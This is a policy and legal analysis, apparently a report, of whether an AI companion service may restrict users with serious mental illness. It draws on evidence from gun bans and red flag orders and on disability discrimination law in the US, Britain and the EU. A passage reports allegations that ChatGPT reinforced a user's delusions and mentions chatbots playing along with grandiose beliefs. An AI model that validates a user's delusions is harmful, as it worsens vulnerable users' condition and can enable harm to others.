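The court cases are about whether the government may ban people with a psychiatric history from having guns. They don't settle whether the ban prevents harm, which matters more to a company considering a similar rule. Much of the evidence on that comes from Jeffrey Swanson, a professor in Duke University's psychiatry department, and his colleagues, who linked patients' health, court and arrest records in Connecticut, Virginia and Florida. They found signs that the ban reduces gun crime among the people it covers, but it covers so few of the people who go on to be violent that the total hardly changes.

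### How much harm comes from serious mental illness

The ban is based on the assumption that serious mental illness makes people dangerous. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) reviews the surveys that tested this. In the first large one, interviewers asked 10,024 adults in Baltimore, St. Louis and Los Angeles whether they had hit, pushed or kicked anyone, or used a weapon against them. About 2% of people with no mental or substance use disorder had done so in the past year, compared with 12% of people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression, and 7% of those who had one of these illnesses but did not misuse alcohol or drugs. After adjustment for other differences, people with mental illness but no alcohol or drug misuse had roughly three times the risk.

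A tripled risk adds little to the total if few people have it. Epidemiologists measure this with the population attributable risk, the share of a harm that would disappear if the high-risk group's rate fell to everyone else's:

Population attributable risk = p(r − 1) ÷ (1 + p(r − 1))

Here p is the group's share of the population and r is its relative risk. If 2% of adults have a serious mental illness and are three times as likely to be violent, the result is about 4%, which matches the survey's estimate. Eliminating the group's added risk would therefore leave about 96% of violence.

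Even the 4% may be too high, because it is calculated as if the illness caused the whole difference in violence. In a study of 802 outpatients with serious mental illness, those who did not misuse drugs or alcohol, had never been victims of violence and did not live around it were violent at about the same rate as the general population, 2% a year. Current symptoms matter more than the diagnosis. In a trial of 1,445 people with schizophrenia, patients with acute delusions, suspicion and a sense of persecution were about three times as likely to commit a serious violent act as those without them.

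Violence is also more common during crises. Averaged across many studies, 8% of outpatients had been violent, compared with 23% of people in psychiatric emergency rooms, 36% of people under involuntary commitment, and 37% of people in a first psychotic episode, before treatment. A background check cannot find that last group because no record of them exists yet. Clinicians also have trouble predicting violence. When researchers followed 357 emergency patients whom psychiatrists expected to be violent, along with a matched group, the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

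McMahon (2020) argues in a law article that the gun bans "do nothing more than reinforce the harmful trope" that people with mental illness are dangerous. The surveys support much of this criticism, but they also show a modest link between serious mental illness and violence.

The link with suicide is much stronger. Swanson, McGinty and colleagues report that people with bipolar disorder or depression die by suicide at 10 to 20 times the usual rate, and people with schizophrenia at 13 times. Between 47% and 74% of suicides are attributable to mental disorders. That range covers all mental disorders, so it is not directly comparable with the 4%, but the broader category cannot explain so large a difference. Suicides also made up 61% of US gun deaths in 2010. A status-based rule is therefore easier to justify when it aims to prevent suicide.

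### The Connecticut study

Connecticut was an unusually good place to study the federal firearm ban. The ban already applied there, but until 2007 the state did not report commitment records to the background-check database, so a patient could deny the commitment and pass the check. Over eight years, researchers followed 23,292 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression who had been hospitalized, voluntarily or involuntarily. They compared violent crime among disqualified patients and other patients, month by month, before and after reporting began.

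These are the annual risks of violent crime among patients with no disqualifying criminal record.

| Group | Before reporting | After reporting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualified on mental health grounds | 6.7% | 3.9% | 42% |
| Voluntary hospital stays only, not disqualified | 5.9% | 3.9% | 34% |

The review by Swanson, McGinty and colleagues gives the first fall as 53%, which does not match its own rates. Crime fell in both groups, so something besides the ban contributed, and only the extra fall among disqualified patients is evidence of the ban's effect. Subtracting one group's fall from the other's gives 0.8 percentage points, or about nine crimes a year among the 1,118 disqualified patients. The researchers estimated 14.

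That is a worthwhile result for a measure that mainly involved sending records to a database. But the state had disqualified only about 7% of these patients on mental health grounds. Among all 15,524 patients without criminal records, the researchers counted 598 violent crimes a year, compared with an expected 612. The review puts the reduction at less than half of 1%, although these figures imply 2.3%, which is also small.

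In Connecticut, disqualified patients would have committed roughly 58 of the 612 expected crimes, or 9%. Reporting prevented about a quarter of those, which reduced the total by a little over 2%. A stricter ban on the same people could not have helped much, because they accounted for so little of the crime. Across the full sample of 23,292, people with no history of court-ordered commitment were responsible for 96% of the violent crimes, according to a later paper by Swanson, Tong and colleagues (2020), *Gun-Related and Other Violent Crime After Involuntary Commitment and Short-Term Emergency Holds*.

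The companion service's numbers are similar. If the 1% of users assumed to have a psychotic disorder had ten times the usual risk, they would also account for about 9% of the people harmed. A version of Rule A that worked as well as Connecticut's reporting would reduce the number of people harmed by about 2%, and the company would have to withhold the feature from 100,000 people.

Background checks made no difference to violent crime among Connecticut patients whom the law already barred from having guns because of a criminal record. These patients were more likely than others to offend again, and people willing to break the law can get guns without visiting a licensed dealer.

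### Virginia and Florida

A newer and larger study, *Firearm Disqualification and Rights Restoration Among Adults with Mental Illness in Virginia* (Swanson, Easter and colleagues, 2025), analysed the records of 128,090 adults with a serious mental illness who had been psychiatric inpatients between 1998 and 2015. After a mental health disqualification, the arrest rate for violent gun crimes fell by 35.9%, while arrests for crimes without guns showed no such decline. This contrast is the strongest evidence that the ban works, because treatment or recovery should have reduced both kinds of crime. Reporting mattered here too. Once the state had sent a person's commitment record to the background-check database, the odds of an arrest for a violent gun crime were about 30% lower than when the ban applied but the record was missing.

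Virginia disqualified about 42% of these patients on mental health grounds, compared with Connecticut's 7%. One reason is that since 2008 Virginia has disqualified people who agree to enter hospital after a temporary detention order. A broader rule can prevent more crime, but it also bans more people who would never have been violent.

The Virginia researchers also traced 261 people who had lost their gun rights and regained them. Police later arrested 14.6% of them for a violent crime, but only four people, or 1.5%, for one involving a gun. Another four died by suicide, two of them with a gun. The researchers call this cause for modest concern. The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and a judge had approved each restoration, so the results cannot show what would happen if the ban expired automatically.

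In Florida, the ban did not cover many of the patients who died. Duke Health's *Study of 81,000 Adults Examines Mental Illness, Gun Violence and Suicide* describes research on 81,704 adults with the same three diagnoses in two counties, over ten years from 2002. Their annual arrest rate for violent crime was 1,687.5 per 100,000, compared with 906.3 for other people, according to Healio (2016). But they used guns in 13% of those crimes, versus 24% in a comparable local population. Two-thirds of the people arrested for violent gun crimes were already under a ban.

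Of the patients, 254 died by suicide, a rate nearly four times the state average. Fifty used a gun, and 36 of those 50 could legally have bought one on the day they died. About a quarter of all the patients had been through an involuntary psychiatric examination without losing their gun rights, because Florida's ban at the time applied only after a commitment.

Swanson, Tong and colleagues compared these short-term holds with commitments among 77,048 Florida patients, whom they followed for an average of six to seven years. Courts had committed 3.6% of them, and another 39.1% had only had a hold of up to 72 hours. Patients with only a hold were arrested for gun-related violent crime at a 55% higher rate than patients with neither. Committed patients, who were subject to the gun ban, did not have a significantly higher rate than patients with neither, although they had more arrests for violence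 without guns.

This fits the idea that the ban works, but people ill enough for a court to commit them may also have less money for guns and fewer friends who could supply them. Police arrested none of the 2,778 committed patients for killing someone with a gun, compared with 22 of the 30,142 who had only had a hold. At the hold-only group's rate, there would be about two arrests among the committed patients, so zero could easily be chance.

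### Patchy records and small groups

A rule based on psychiatric status depends on records of that status, and American states differ widely in how they keep them. Betz, Bowen and colleagues (2023) checked the laws of every state in *State Reporting Requirements for Involuntary Holds, Court-Ordered Guardianship*. About 40 states require officials to report a court-ordered commitment to the federal background-check database. Only 13 require a report when a court finds someone unable to manage their affairs, and only California and Washington require one after a short-term emergency hold. In January 2023 the database held 22 mental health records from Wyoming and 1,197,677 from California. Two people with the same psychiatric history can therefore get different results when they try to buy a gun, depending on the state where they fell ill.

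In 2007 a student shot and killed 32 people at Virginia Tech. A court had earlier found him dangerous and ordered outpatient treatment, but Virginia was reporting only inpatient orders for background checks, so he was able to buy the guns.

States have sent far more records since then. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports that mental health reasons accounted for 0.5% of FBI purchase denials in 2005 and 6.4% in 2017. But by the end of 2013 the database held about three million of these records, and more than 99% had never led to a denied sale. Some of the people listed may have been deterred from trying to buy a gun, and others never wanted one.

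Better reporting would not solve the problem of size. *Simulating the bounds of plausibility* (Keyes, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) modelled New York City with 800,000 simulated adults, whose neighbourhoods, social ties and criminal records were matched to real data. It simulated either five-year bans on gun ownership for various groups or higher gun prices for everyone, and counted the gun homicides.

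| Measure | Adults covered | Share of the group disarmed | Fall in gun homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after a psychiatric hospital stay or an alcohol-related conviction | 0.23% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Ban after a drug misdemeanour or a domestic violence restraining order | 1.03% | 25% | 5.2% |
| Ban after any other criminal conviction | 2.30% | 12% | 5.3% |
| Gun prices 18% higher | Everyone | Does not apply | 5.4% |

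Disarming everyone in the first group did less than disarming a quarter of the second. Because the first group includes people with alcohol-related convictions, who are at much higher risk of gun violence, a ban based only on hospital stays would presumably achieve a reduction of less than 2%. In the model, the four measures together reduced gun homicide by about 12%.

The price result assumes that a 1% price rise cuts gun ownership by 1%, but researchers have little data on how buyers respond. Keyes and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and it does not cover suicide, where a psychiatric ban would have more scope to prevent deaths. Still, the comparison is relevant to an AI company, because changing how the chatbot answers everyone is a population-wide measure that also reaches people who are not on any list, such as a student in a first psychiatric episode.

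### Orders that turn on behaviour

Some states now also use extreme risk protection orders, or red flag orders, which are temporary court orders that remove a person's guns because of dangerous behaviour. *Perceived consequences of extreme risk protection orders* reports that 22 states have them and describes California's version. In California, police, close relatives, roommates, dating partners and some colleagues can ask a judge for an order. A temporary or emergency order lasts 21 days and is followed by a hearing that the person can attend. A final order can last up to five years.

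Tomsich, Pear and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of California’s gun violence restraining order law*, interviewed people who had worked to get the law passed. One obstacle was the belief that emergency psychiatric holds already covered the problem. A psychiatrist explained that a hold requires the danger to come from a mental illness. Someone who plans to shoot up a workplace because he hates his former boss does not qualify.

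The people who receive these orders are a mixed group. An early evaluation of Connecticut's similar law, cited by Tomsich and colleagues, found that almost 80% of those whose guns police removed had no history of diagnosed mental illness. MDedge's *Gun policy reform related to mental illness ‘a complex puzzle’* (2018) reports that a later study found 46% had a mental health or substance abuse record, a wider category than diagnosed mental illness. *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* examined 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. About 44% cited suicidal threats, plans or thoughts, and about 51% cited threats against others. Judges granted 77.5% of the final orders.

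The best-known measure of benefit is the number of orders needed to prevent one suicide. Miller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed*, put it at 22. Because nobody can observe a suicide that did not happen, they combined data on suicides by each method among people under Connecticut orders, how often attempts by each method are fatal, and the methods used by handgun owners who died by suicide in California. In outline, they estimated how many people under orders would have died if they had still had guns and had used them as often as the California owners.

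Saving one life for every 22 temporary orders is a very good result by public health standards. But that figure depends on Connecticut gun owners behaving like Californian ones, and on the order leaving the person without a gun.

Studies of whole populations have had mixed results. *Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California's Gun Violence Restraining Order Law* (Pear, Wintemute and colleagues, 2022) found no significant reduction in gun assaults or gun self-harm in San Diego County over the law's first four years.

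The latest multi-state estimate is more favourable but less believable. In *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) compared counties in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New Mexico and Rhode Island, which passed these laws between 2018 and 2020, with counties in eight states that passed no gun laws from 2016 to 2022. They chose the four states because none passed another gun law in the same year or the next, so other gun laws could not explain a change. In the year after passage, gun suicides were 3.79 per 100,000 people lower than the comparison predicted. They converted this into 675 deaths prevented and found no significant rise in suicides by other means that year.

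The average gun suicide rate in those four states over the whole study was 2.1 per 100,000, or about 370 deaths a year. If the law prevented 675, the rate would have nearly tripled without it. The margin of error for the estimated reduction runs from 0.83 to 6.74 per 100,000, and the low end, about 150 deaths, is more plausible. The estimates for the year of passage and for later years were not statistically significant, and the later ones also include the effects of newer gun laws.

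Like the mental health ban, these orders could save lives without visibly changing a state's death rate. If all 6,634 petitions in the six states had led to orders, and every 22 orders had saved one life, they would have prevented about 300 suicides over several years. A conduct-based rule is not inherently better at reducing total deaths, but it restricts far fewer people for each death it prevents, and for a limited time.

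### Whether bans keep people from treatment

Critics fear that gun bans discourage people from getting psychiatric help. The worry is most plausible for laws that involve clinicians. Since 2013, New York has required mental health professionals to report patients they think are likely to be violent, so that police can check for handgun permits and take the guns. Illinois extended its reporting duties the same year to cover people admitted to psychiatric hospitals. Swanson, McGinty and colleagues warned that such laws could deter people from seeking care and add to stigma, but they cited no study measuring either effect.

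Limited evidence from Connecticut runs against the claim that gun restrictions deter people from seeking treatment. MDedge reports that 12% of people whose guns police took were in public mental health treatment before the removal, and 29% were afterwards. Police took 55% of these people to a hospital at the time of the removal, so the increase shows that a crisis can bring someone into care. It doesn't refute the critics, because the figures don't include people who avoided doctors to keep their guns.

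The federal ban also gives patients little reason to avoid ordinary treatment, because voluntary care does not disqualify them from owning a gun. Under Rule A, a diagnosis alone would end a user's access to the feature, so someone with early symptoms who valued their companion would have a much more direct reason to put off seeing a psychiatrist.

The evidence on stigma is better. Swanson, McGinty and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants read a news story about a mass shooting by a man with a mental illness. Compared with participants who read nothing, they rated people with serious mental illness in general as more dangerous and wanted more distance from them. A sign-up page that turns away people with schizophrenia might affect readers less than such a story, but it would convey a similar message to 10 million people a week.

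### What carries over to AI services

A seller cannot supply a gun that won't fire when its owner is psychotic, so the law can only let people have a gun or keep it from them. The companion service, however, can change its chatbot for everyone or for one user in the middle of a conversation, for example by making it challenge a delusion or by switching off role-play for an evening. The gun studies compare a ban with leaving a person armed, but Rule A has to be better than a safer chatbot, which is a much harder test.

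Gun restrictions can prevent suicide for a reason that is also specific to guns, which are deadlier than most alternatives, and many people in a crisis do not switch to another method. When Switzerland halved the number of guns in army reservists' homes, suicides by other methods offset only about one in five of the gun suicides prevented. A user who loses one chatbot can open another within minutes, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and there is no national database to stop them. Guns have such a database, yet two-thirds of the people arrested for violent gun crimes in the Florida study were already banned from having guns.

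The lesson about coverage does apply to AI services, because it depends only on how harm is spread across a population. The problem of first episodes applies too, since gun records and Rule A both tend to miss them. Enforcement also matters, because Connecticut's ban had no measurable effect on patients without criminal records until the state reported them. Rule A relies on users' own answers, so it resembles the ban before reporting began.

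Rule C has more in common with an extreme risk protection order, since both depend on behaviour and end automatically. But a judge hears evidence before making a long order, while software would start the pause. Taking away a gun also removes a means of killing, whereas pausing a chat leaves the user alone with the belief that triggered the pause.

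## When refusing a user is disability discrimination

A user who loses long-memory role-play under the company's own rule has to rely mainly on discrimination statutes. The main federal one is Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, which applies to businesses open to the public. A court would ask whether the user has a disability as the ADA defines it, whether the ADA covers the service, and whether the rule discriminates. Most users whom Rules A and B restrict could probably show that they have a disability. In California's federal courts, they would probably fail to show that the ADA covers the service, though a California statute may serve them better.

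### Who is protected

A person can qualify for protection in any of three ways. The first is to have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as thinking, concentrating, sleeping or brain function. Courts once read this narrowly, but Congress overruled them in 2008. A condition that comes and goes now counts if it would be limiting when active, and courts must ignore the benefits of medication. The Justice Department's regulations name schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, major depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder among the conditions that should easily qualify. The teacher therefore legally has a disability, even though she is well.

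The second route is having a record of such an impairment. It covers people who have recovered and people whose records are wrong, such as a man a hospital once misdiagnosed with schizophrenia.

The third route is being "regarded as" having an impairment. A person qualifies if a business treats them worse because of an actual or perceived impairment, even if the business does not think the impairment limits them. The business has a defense if it shows that the impairment is both minor and transitory, meaning expected to last six months or less. Few judges would consider an episode of psychosis minor, even if it was short.

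This third route may protect people whom Rule B flags by mistake. The novelist has no disorder, but if the software treats her paranoid narrator as a sign of psychosis and the company withdraws the feature, the company has acted on a perceived impairment. The company could reply that no employee believed she had a disorder and that the software only estimated a probability. Courts have rarely considered that argument, and it looks weak because the company wrote a rule to act on the software's inference. If it fails, most people with a possible claim against Rule B will be healthy, since about sixteen of every seventeen flags would be wrong.

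People who qualify only by the third route can challenge the refusal, but the ADA does not entitle them to a reasonable modification, which is a change to a business's rules to accommodate a disability. The man who threatens his former partner has no claim by any route when Rule C pauses his chat, because he has no disorder and the company did not treat him as having one.

### Whether the ADA covers an online-only service

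Title III forbids discrimination by anyone who runs a "place of public accommodation". The definition has twelve categories, including hotels, restaurants, theatres, shops and service establishments. Congress wrote it before the internet was widely used, and courts disagree about whether a business with no physical premises can qualify.

The Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits require a physical place, so a website is covered there only if it has a connection, or nexus, to one. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), in which a blind man could not order from the company's website or app. He won on this point because the site and app sold food from real restaurants. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Passes On Domino's ADA Website Case* (2019) notes that only a case about a web-only or app-only business would directly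 raise the disagreement among the circuits.

Companies with no premises usually win in these courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim against GoDaddy, which registers and hosts websites, by a man who had dealt with it only online. *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026* (Nakata, 2026) reports that the judge did not let him amend his complaint because no amendment could supply the missing physical place.

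The closest precedent for a chatbot company is *Young v. Facebook, Inc.* (2011), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Facebook disabled the account of Karen Beth Young, who has bipolar disorder, for sending too many friend requests to strangers. She drove from Maryland to California to speak to someone, and a receptionist gave her a form. Facebook restored her account but permanently disabled it within days. She sued, arguing that Facebook should have provided customer service suited to people with mental disabilities.

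Judge Jeremy Fogel held that Facebook "operates only in cyberspace" and so is not a place of public accommodation. Young could not rely on Facebook's headquarters, because Facebook does not offer its services to the public there, or on the shops that sell Facebook gift cards, because Facebook does not run them. *Facebook's Website Isn't Governed by the ADA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how a later court followed this ruling in *Lloyd v. Facebook*. The companion service also exists only online, so it would have the same defence.

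Other courts do not require a physical place. The First Circuit reasoned in 1994 that Congress could not have meant to protect people who walk into an office to buy a service but not people who buy the same service by telephone. The Seventh Circuit has remarked that an insurer cannot refuse a disabled customer over the internet, just as a furniture store cannot refuse one at the door. More recently, a federal court in Minnesota let a claim against the yarn seller Lion Brand go ahead. According to Seyfarth's *Minnesota District Court Says Web-Only Businesses Are Subject to Title III*, the court had no ruling to follow from its own appeals court, the Eighth Circuit.

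Trial judges in New York disagree about whether a stand-alone website is covered, and the Second Circuit has not settled the question. Chief Judge Laura Swain held in *Mejia v. High Brew Coffee* (2024) that it is not. BCLP's *SDNY Chief Judge Holds That Stand-Alone Website Is Not a Place of* lists the Eleventh Circuit as agreeing with her, but this is unreliable because that court vacated its 2021 decision on the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie.

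No reported decision appears to address whether a chatbot service is a public accommodation. Nearly all the website cases concern blind customers whose screen-reading software does not work with a site, and some judges may hesitate to make companies rebuild their websites when Congress never described such a duty. A challenge to Rule A would avoid that difficulty, because the company would only have to stop refusing people. The Seventh Circuit's remark about the insurer fits Rule A almost exactly. But the argument that a "place" means a physical place would be just as strong against a user excluded by Rule A as against a blind shopper.

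The Justice Department, which enforces Title III, has not resolved the question either. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in a case against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, accepts that Title III applies to web accessibility "for places of public accommodation", but leaves open whether an online-only business is such a place. The department sued Uber in 2025, but under a separate part of Title III that covers transport companies. It has been less active on websites under the current administration, according to Jenkins, Launey and Egan (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) predicts no new rule for private businesses.

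The result may therefore depend on where the user sues. A user who sues in Boston could rely on the First Circuit's view. But if the company's terms send disputes to federal court in California, as technology companies' terms often do, the judge there must apply the Ninth Circuit's view.

### Whether the rule screens people out

If Title III does cover the service, the user's case becomes much easier. The U.S. Code defines discrimination to include eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people from fully and equally enjoying a service, unless the business can show that the criteria are necessary for providing it. This provision covers individual features as well as whole services, so the company cannot defend Rule A by pointing out that excluded users keep the ordinary chatbot.

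Some criteria exclude disabled people openly. ADA National Network's *Can a public accommodation use eligibility criteria* gives the example of a shop that bars all deaf people. Other criteria tend to exclude disabled people indirectly, such as a shop's rule that customers paying by cheque must show a driver's licence, which blind people cannot get. The user does not have to show that the company disliked disabled people.

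Rule A openly excludes disabled users, and it also conflicts with a separate restriction on unnecessary questions about disability. The Justice Department's *Title III Technical Assistance Manual* gives the example of a shop that breaks the law by asking applicants for a store card about their mental health history, which has no bearing on whether they will pay. A summer camp may ask parents for medical information that it needs to keep children safe, but may not use the answers to keep disabled children out. Even if the company asks for safety reasons, as the camp does, Rule A uses the answers to exclude disabled people, which the camp may not do.

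Licensing bodies have already tried rules like this one. In 1995 a federal judge stopped Virginia's bar examiners from asking applicants whether they had been treated for a mental or emotional disorder in the past five years, partly because the question worked badly. Fewer than 1% of applicants answered yes, though such disorders are far more common. In 2014 the Justice Department told Louisiana's bar authorities that their questions about diagnosis violated the ADA and that they should ask about conduct instead. Both cases fell under Title II of the ADA, which covers public bodies, but the rule on screening out people with disabilities is nearly the same for private businesses.

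Rule B involves no questions, but it still makes freedom from an apparent disorder a condition of using the feature. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA's employment provisions, described a similar problem in guidance on hiring software in May 2022. If a chatbot rejects applicants with long gaps in their work history, it may unlawfully screen out someone whose gap was caused by a disability, and the employer can be responsible even if another company built the software. The commission removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after President Trump took office and revoked the previous administration's order on AI. The guidance never applied to customers, and a user's lawyer can no longer cite it as the agency's current view. But its removal did not change the ADA, and the lawyer can still make the same argument.

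The threat part of Rule C is the easiest to defend, because serious mental illness is only modestly linked to violence. But the part about developing delusions probably tends to screen out people with psychotic disorders.

A rule that screens out people with disabilities can still be lawful if it is necessary. The company could not say that role-play only works for people without bipolar disorder, so it would have to defend the rule on safety grounds, for which the law requires evidence of actual risk.

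### Changing a rule for one person

Title III also requires reasonable modifications when a disabled person needs them to use a service, unless the change would fundamentally alter what the business offers. The Supreme Court explained the test in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made walking dangerous, asked to ride in a cart at tournaments where players had to walk. The organisers argued that the fatigue of walking was part of the contest. The Court looked at Martin himself, who was more tired in a cart than his opponents were on foot, and held that letting him ride would not change the nature of the competition. A business therefore cannot refuse a modification merely because its rule makes sense for customers in general.

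For the teacher, the obvious modification would be an exception to Rule A based on a letter from her psychiatrist. That would give her access, but it would not make Rule A lawful for everyone else.

Under Rule C, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask the company to have a person review pauses triggered by unwanted violent thoughts. A user with schizophrenia who has held the same odd but harmless belief for years might ask to continue the chat without role-play. Both requests seem reasonable for a company that already has reviewers. Demanding that the chatbot endorse the belief would not be reasonable, because it would defeat the rule's purpose.

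Courts can reject a requested modification as unreasonable. In August 2026 the Second Circuit did so, ruling against disabled riders who wanted Lyft to provide more wheelchair-accessible cars, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Lyft In Wheelchair Access, Disability Bias Suit*. Changing a moderation setting costs far less than finding more vehicles, but human review of pauses would take many staff.

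The user usually has to ask for a modification, which works poorly for someone in a psychotic episode and fails if nobody answers. Young could not get past Facebook's automated replies. Judge Fogel dismissed her case but noted that losing the account had affected her more because of her bipolar disorder, and he urged companies to consider how automated customer service affects vulnerable people.

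### When the listed conduct is a symptom

Rule C restricts people for what they write, and a user with schizophrenia may write such things because of the illness. The hardest question for a conduct-based rule is whether that makes the restriction discriminatory. Most of the relevant US decisions are employment cases.

Employers have generally been able to enforce conduct rules even when a disability caused the breach. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), a company had a policy of not rehiring people who had broken its rules, and it refused to rehire a man who had left after testing positive for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that such a policy is a legitimate reason for refusing, and one that does not depend on disability, even though the man said he had since recovered from addiction. The First Circuit, which takes the broad view of what Title III covers, decided in 1998 that a private school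 did not have to relax its code of conduct for a disruptive boy with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The Ninth Circuit is more protective. In *Humphrey v. Memorial Hospitals Association* (2001), a hospital dismissed a transcriber whose obsessive-compulsive rituals made her late or absent. The court held that conduct resulting from a disability is part of the disability, and that a jury could find the hospital had dismissed her because of her disability. Other courts have been reluctant to go that far.

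A user could also argue that the list of delusional statements is only a stand-in for a diagnosis. The Supreme Court made the general point in a 1993 case about abortion protests: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." A rule against saying that one hears voices would be almost as clear a stand-in for a diagnosis.

The most useful question seems to be whether the company would have a reason to stop the conduct if illness had not caused it. It plainly has one for threats and stalking. According to Bloomberg Government, the complaint against OpenAI over the man whose account a judge kept blocked alleges that ChatGPT drove his delusions. It also alleges that he used ChatGPT to produce false clinical reports portraying his former girlfriend as dangerous, which he sent to her family and friends. Even if he did this because he was ill, it harmed someone else, and the ADA would hardly require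 a company to let him continue.

Saying that aircraft are stealing one's thoughts harms nobody else. The company still has a good reason to act, because a chatbot that plays along may make things worse for the user. But that reason applies equally to users with no disorder who are coming to believe in their own grand scientific discovery, as Allan Brooks did, or in a dangerous spiritual mission. If Rule C pauses all such chats when the belief is escalating, the company can argue that it is responding to a kind of conversation that goes wrong. If Rule C lists only textbook symptoms of schizophrenia and ignores every other escalating belief, a judge would have good grounds to treat it as Rule B in another form.

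### What a user can win

A user who wins a private Title III case can get a court order and legal fees but not damages, so users have little reason to sue over one lost feature. The user must also show a real intention to use the service again. A blind man in New York lost on this point in August 2026, when a judge found that he did not genuinely want to buy from the leather-goods site he was suing. A user attached to an AI companion would have less difficulty showing that intention. The Attorney General can seek damages for victims and civil penalties, but may choose not to bring a case.

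California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is a greater financial risk to the company. It covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and a user who wins receives at least $4,000 per offence plus legal fees. In the Fashion Nova case, the Justice Department opposed a settlement that, according to Jenkins and colleagues, would have given blind customers nationwide only a promise of a better website, while those in California would have shared about $2.43 million, up to $4,000 per household.

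A plaintiff can win under California's Unruh Act by proving either a breach of the ADA or intentional discrimination. The ADA route does not help against an online-only company, because the state's Court of Appeal held in 2022 that the ADA does not cover purely digital retail websites. Troutman Pepper (2022) describes the court as unwilling to treat Congress's inaction as a decision to cover them. A claim of intentional discrimination does not require a physical place. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court let a lawyer sue an online payments company whose terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers, even though he had never signed up.

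*Website Accessibility Under the ADA and Local Laws* (Reiter and Mazanec, 2026) summarises California law as exempting online-only websites under both the ADA and state law. That is a fair warning to blind plaintiffs suing over a badly coded page, but openly refusing a user is different. Young lost her Unruh claim because, as the judge put it, Facebook treated all users "in the same cold, automated way". Rule A treats users differently by design, and its text would be the evidence of intent. Rule B carries nearly as much legal risk, because the Unruh Act also protects people whom a business wrongly perceives as disabled. If one in ten of the 106,230 people whom Rule B might flag in a week lived in California and proved a claim, the minimum awards would total about $42 million. Rule C would be much safer, since the unequal effects of a neutral policy are not enough to show intent.

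Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. It does not require a physical place either. It would not cover most consumer AI companies, because selling a product to the government does not count as receiving assistance. But a university that takes federal money and gives its students the companion service could be liable for applying Rule A to them. Students could win a court order and, for intentional discrimination, compensation for financial loss, but in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress.

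| US law | Does it cover an online-only service? | What a private claimant can win |
|---|---|---|
| ADA, Title III | Courts disagree | Court order and legal fees |
| Unruh Act (California) | Yes, for intentional discrimination | At least $4,000 per offence, court order and legal fees |
| Rehabilitation Act, Section 504 | Yes, if the programme receives federal assistance | Court order, legal fees and, for intentional discrimination, compensation but not for distress |

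Other states have their own statutes. In *Mejia*, Judge Swain rejected the federal claim and left the claims under New York State and City law for a state court, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Websites Are Not Places of Public Accommodation Subject to Title III*. A company that wins on Title III may therefore have to defend the same rule again in state court.

### Britain

The argument about places does not arise under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which applies to anyone providing a service to the public. Its definition of disability is narrower than the American one because the impairment must have a substantial effect on everyday activities that has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months, or is likely to recur. As in the United States, courts disregard the benefit of treatment, and past disabilities count. The teacher would qualify, but the student in a first psychotic episode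 might not yet.

The act forbids several kinds of discrimination, which apply differently to the three rules. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of disability, and a company cannot justify it. Rule A looks like direct discrimination. The company might reply that the rule depends on diagnosis, and that someone with a single brief episode has a diagnosis but no disability. If a court accepted that, the company would still have to justify the rule under one of the other kinds of discrimination.

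Direct discrimination can also be based on a mistaken belief that someone is disabled, but this is harder to prove in Britain. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police force rejected an officer with slight hearing loss because it feared she would become unable to do front-line work. The Court of Appeal found discrimination because the force believed she had, or would develop, a condition that met the legal definition of disability. Under Rule B, the company may believe only that the novelist shows signs of psychosis this week, which might not be enough.

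Discrimination arising from disability is the category most relevant to Rule C. It occurs when a business treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, such as a delusional statement. The business has a defence if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known. Otherwise it must show that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *City of York Council v Grosset* (2018), a school dismissed a teacher with cystic fibrosis for showing a violent horror film to a class. Stress linked to his illness had impaired his judgment, and the Court of Appeal upheld his claim although the school had not known of that link. British courts therefore consider openly whether the response to a symptom was proportionate, while American courts often avoid that question by separating conduct from disability. A one-evening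 pause with a way to object would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

A neutral rule that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the provider can justify it in the same way. Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments and plan for disabled customers in general without waiting for a request, which matters most for someone too unwell to ask. A successful claimant can recover damages, including for injured feelings.

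### The EU and the UN disability convention

The European Union has no general law against refusing a consumer because of disability. Its 2000 directive on equal treatment covers employment, and a 2008 proposal to extend protection to goods and services has never won the unanimous support it needs from member governments. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires online shops, banking services and some other services to be usable by disabled people. The act is about design, so it could make the companion service fix its sign-up page, but it does not forbid the service to turn someone away for having schizophrenia.

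National law fills much of the gap. France's criminal code punishes refusing a service because of a person's disability or state of health. Germany's equal treatment law prohibits disability discrimination in standard contracts that businesses offer to large numbers of customers, though it allows different treatment for an objective reason. A company operating across the EU therefore needs to check each country's law before adopting Rule A.

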